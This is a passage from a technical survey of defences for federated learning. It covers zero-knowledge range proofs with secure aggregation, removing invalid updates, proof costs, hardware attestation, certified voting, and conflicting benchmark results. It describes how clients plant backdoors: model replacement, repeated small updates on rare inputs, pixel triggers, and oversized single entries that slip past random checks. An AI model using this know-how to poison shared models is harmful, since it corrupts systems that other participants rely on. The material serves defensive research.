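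Each client first hides every entry $w$ of its update with a random mask $r$. It sends the remainder of $g^w h^r$ after division by a large prime, where $g$ and $h$ are public numbers. For example, with the prime 23, $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, a client with the value 2 and the mask 5 computes $2^2 \cdot 3^5 = 972$ and sends the remainder, 6. Another client with the value 3 and the mask 4 computes $2^3 \cdot 3^4 = 648$ and sends 4. The server multiplies the two messages and gets 24, which has remainder 1. The server learns from secure aggregation that the masks add up to 9, so it searches for the total $s$ for which $2^s \cdot 3^9$ also has remainder 1, and finds $s = 5$. Working systems use groups so large that nobody can reverse a single client's message, but the total is small enough to find by searching.

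The client then proves that each hidden entry lies in a permitted range. If the limit applies to the length of the whole update, the client also hides the square of every entry and proves that each square is correct and that their sum is below the limit. It still needs the range proof because arithmetic on the hidden values wraps around. In the small example it wraps at 11, so an entry of 5 has the square 25, which counts as 3 and would pass a limit of 4.

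The server also has to choose a limit on the length of clients' updates without seeing those lengths. Lycklama and colleagues let the clients report their own lengths and set the limit at 1.5 times the median report. A minority of dishonest clients can shift the median only a little, and the limit tightens as honest updates shrink during training. With the best settings, the limit fell as low as 0.24 in training on handwritten digits.

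### What a small update can still do

A valid proof guarantees that the update's norm does not exceed the limit. This gives the server the same protection as norm clipping on visible updates, but the proof guarantees nothing about the update's direction or the data behind it.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the size of each client's update. Without a limit, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round by model replacement. A suitable limit prevented this for common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, and for rare ones, such as Southwest planes. It also stops a single very large update from ruining the average.

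A patient attacker can still succeed with rare inputs. One dishonest client took part in every round, alongside 29 honest clients for digits and 39 for photographs. Under the limit, a backdoor on common inputs never worked more than 10% of the time, but a backdoor on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs. Each malicious update was small, but the effect accumulated because few honest clients held examples that would push the model back. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to common images had the same effect as choosing rare ones. It raised the backdoor's success rate by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for photographs.

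These results explain most of the disagreement between Sun and colleagues, who found that clipping worked, and Wang and colleagues, who bypassed it with rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no limit on the size of updates can stop every attack of this kind, because a model has to learn from rare examples to do well on them. They consider the remaining attack impractical among phones, but a hospital may join every round, which would give an attacker there more opportunities.

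The limit also works less well when more clients are dishonest. The backdoor on common digits worked more than half the time when the attacker controlled 27% of the clients in each round.

### Removing a bad update from the sum

A failed proof shows that an update is invalid, but the server may still be unable to finish the round, because the masks cancel only if every client's message is in the sum. According to *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), RoFL has to abandon the round. One client could then stop training altogether by sending an invalid update every round, which is itself an availability attack.

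EIFFeL avoids this by having the clients check one another. Each client splits its update into pieces, one for each client. A small group of dishonest clients learns nothing from its pieces, but a larger group can rebuild the update. The clients jointly verify a proof that each hidden update is valid, add up their pieces of the valid updates only, and send the sums to the server. This works if fewer than a third of the clients are dishonest.

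The condition can be almost any calculation on a single update, so the server can enforce more than a size limit. One of the checks that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested compares the update's direction with one computed on trusted data, much as FLTrust does. The server cannot use clustering, because that requires comparing clients with each other. Both the protection against backdoors or availability attacks and the harm to unusual honest clients therefore depend on which check the operator picks. EIFFeL guarantees that every honest client's update is included in the sum, but its definition assumes that honest updates pass the check. A client can always shrink its update to meet a size limit, but a children's hospital cannot change the direction of its update to match a general hospital's.

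### What the proofs cost

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) compares how much data each client has to send per round. Its figures are for 1,000 clients and 262,144 parameters, with protection against up to 5% dishonest clients.

| Method | Data sent per client | Can drop an invalid update and finish the round |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | – |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.0 MB | No |
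| RoFL | more than 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL (extrapolated) | 240 GB | Yes |
| ACORN, detection only | 1.0 MB | No |
| ACORN, with removal | 1.4 MB | Yes |

EIFFeL's figure is so high because its traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used it with 100 clients and compressed each update to 10,000 numbers. A round took about 20 seconds, and each client sent and received 132 MB. Compressing the updates of a 273,000-parameter network to that size lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven percentage points.

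RoFL needs a separate hidden value for every parameter. For 262,000 parameters, creating the proofs took about 155 seconds on a 16-processor machine and about 500 on a two-processor one, and the server spent 20 seconds checking each client. Most of this work is unnecessary if the server checks only a random selection of entries after the client has committed to all of them. Checking about 3,700 entries reduces the client's work to 9 seconds and, if at least 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, misses the violation less than once in a hundred million attempts. But an attacker who makes a single entry enormous would escape nearly every time. Bell and colleagues raise this objection to another system with random checks, since changing one or a few entries by a large amount can corrupt a model.

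ACORN hides the whole update behind one 256-bit value and proves limits on all entries at once. A laptop needs less than 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters. In the version that removes bad updates, pairs of clients commit to the masks they share, so a mismatch reveals cheating unless both clients are dishonest. Repeating this check takes extra rounds of messages, which is awkward with phones that lose their connection.

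The work grows in proportion to the size of the model. At ACORN's speed, a model with 10 million parameters, the largest that Google had trained in its newer system, would take each client nearly an hour per round. Language models with billions of parameters are far too large for these methods unless clients train only a small part of the model.

### Hardware that vouches for the program

Protected hardware of the kind OpenFL uses can show the server which program produced an update, which is called attestation. If every client has such hardware, an attacker can no longer send a made-up update, whether to plant a backdoor or to lower accuracy. The program can also enforce the size limit without a cryptographic proof.

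Hardware attestation can stop clients from forging updates, but not from training on poisoned data. Lycklama and colleagues found that, when the size of updates was limited, poisoned data planted backdoors on rare inputs at least half as well as forged updates did. Attestation therefore adds little against a patient attacker once a size limit is in place. It also requires the operator to trust the hardware maker, and many phones and hospital computers don't support it.

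### Guarantees from voting

All these defences can fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer to a particular input. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe two certified defences that need only sums of updates, so they can be combined with secure aggregation.

In the first, the server trains many models, each with a different random group of clients, and the models vote on every input. Suppose there are $n$ clients, of which $m$ are dishonest, and each group has $k$ members. The share of groups with at least one dishonest member is

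$$q = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of all these models and moves them from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by $2q$. An answer that leads by more than $2q$ is therefore safe, whatever the dishonest clients do. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them dishonest, and groups of ten, $q$ is 18.4%. An answer with 70% of the votes against 30% leads by 40 points, more than the required 36.7, so it is certified.

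Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the models' vote is right by a large enough lead. If the vote is right on 90% of inputs, but by the necessary lead on only 60% of inputs, the certified accuracy is 60%, and no attack by 20 clients can push accuracy on the test set below that. The guarantee covers both backdoors and availability attacks. For a stop sign with a sticker, it means that the answer is the one an ensemble of honest clients would have given for the same stickered sign, even if that answer is wrong.

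This defence lowers ordinary accuracy, because each model learns from ten clients instead of 1,000. Larger groups would improve accuracy, but with 100 clients per group, 88% of the groups contain a dishonest member, and no lead in the vote can be big enough to guarantee the result. Small groups also weaken the privacy that secure aggregation is meant to provide. Bell and colleagues put the minimum number of clients in a sum at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the use. The operator also has to train and run all the models. The calculation applies to the votes of all possible groups, so an operator who trains a few hundred models can only estimate the lead, with a margin for error.

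The second defence, CRFL, is for backdoors. The server clips the combined model and adds noise during training. At test time, many copies of the model with different random noise vote on each input. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading answers get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, a standard result for this kind of voting says that the answer stays the same for every model whose parameters lie within a distance of

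$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and votes of 90% to 10%, the distance is about 0.013. To turn this into a guarantee about clients, the operator has to show that the attacker cannot move the final model further than that, which requires limits on how many clients are dishonest, how often they take part and how much they can change. More noise widens the safe distance but makes the copies less accurate, and the smart-home test showed how steep that loss can be.

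### Opposite results for the same rules

The FLTrust and FLAME papers both test Krum and the median against backdoors on CIFAR-10, and they reach opposite conclusions.

| Rule | Backdoor success, FLTrust tests | Accuracy, FLTrust tests | Backdoor success, FLAME tests | Accuracy, FLAME tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100% | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| Krum | 7% | 56% | 100% | 57% |
| Median | 96% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
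| The paper's own defence | 2% | 82% | 0% | 92% |

Krum probably did better in Cao and colleagues' tests than in the FLAME tests because the attacks differed. Cao and colleagues' attackers enlarge their updates a hundredfold, which puts them far from all the others, so Krum does not select them. The FLAME attackers train their models to stay close to honest ones, and Krum readily selects their updates. The median may have done better in the FLAME tests because each client there held a random selection of images, while clients in the other study held uneven mixtures, which leave more room for a false value to affect the median.

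Each paper ranks its own defence first. The FLAME comparison does not include FLTrust, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the data. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates, stopped the backdoor completely on Reddit posts, where users differ a lot, and failed completely on the photographs. Adaptive Federated Averaging had the opposite results because it discards clients that differ too much from the rest.
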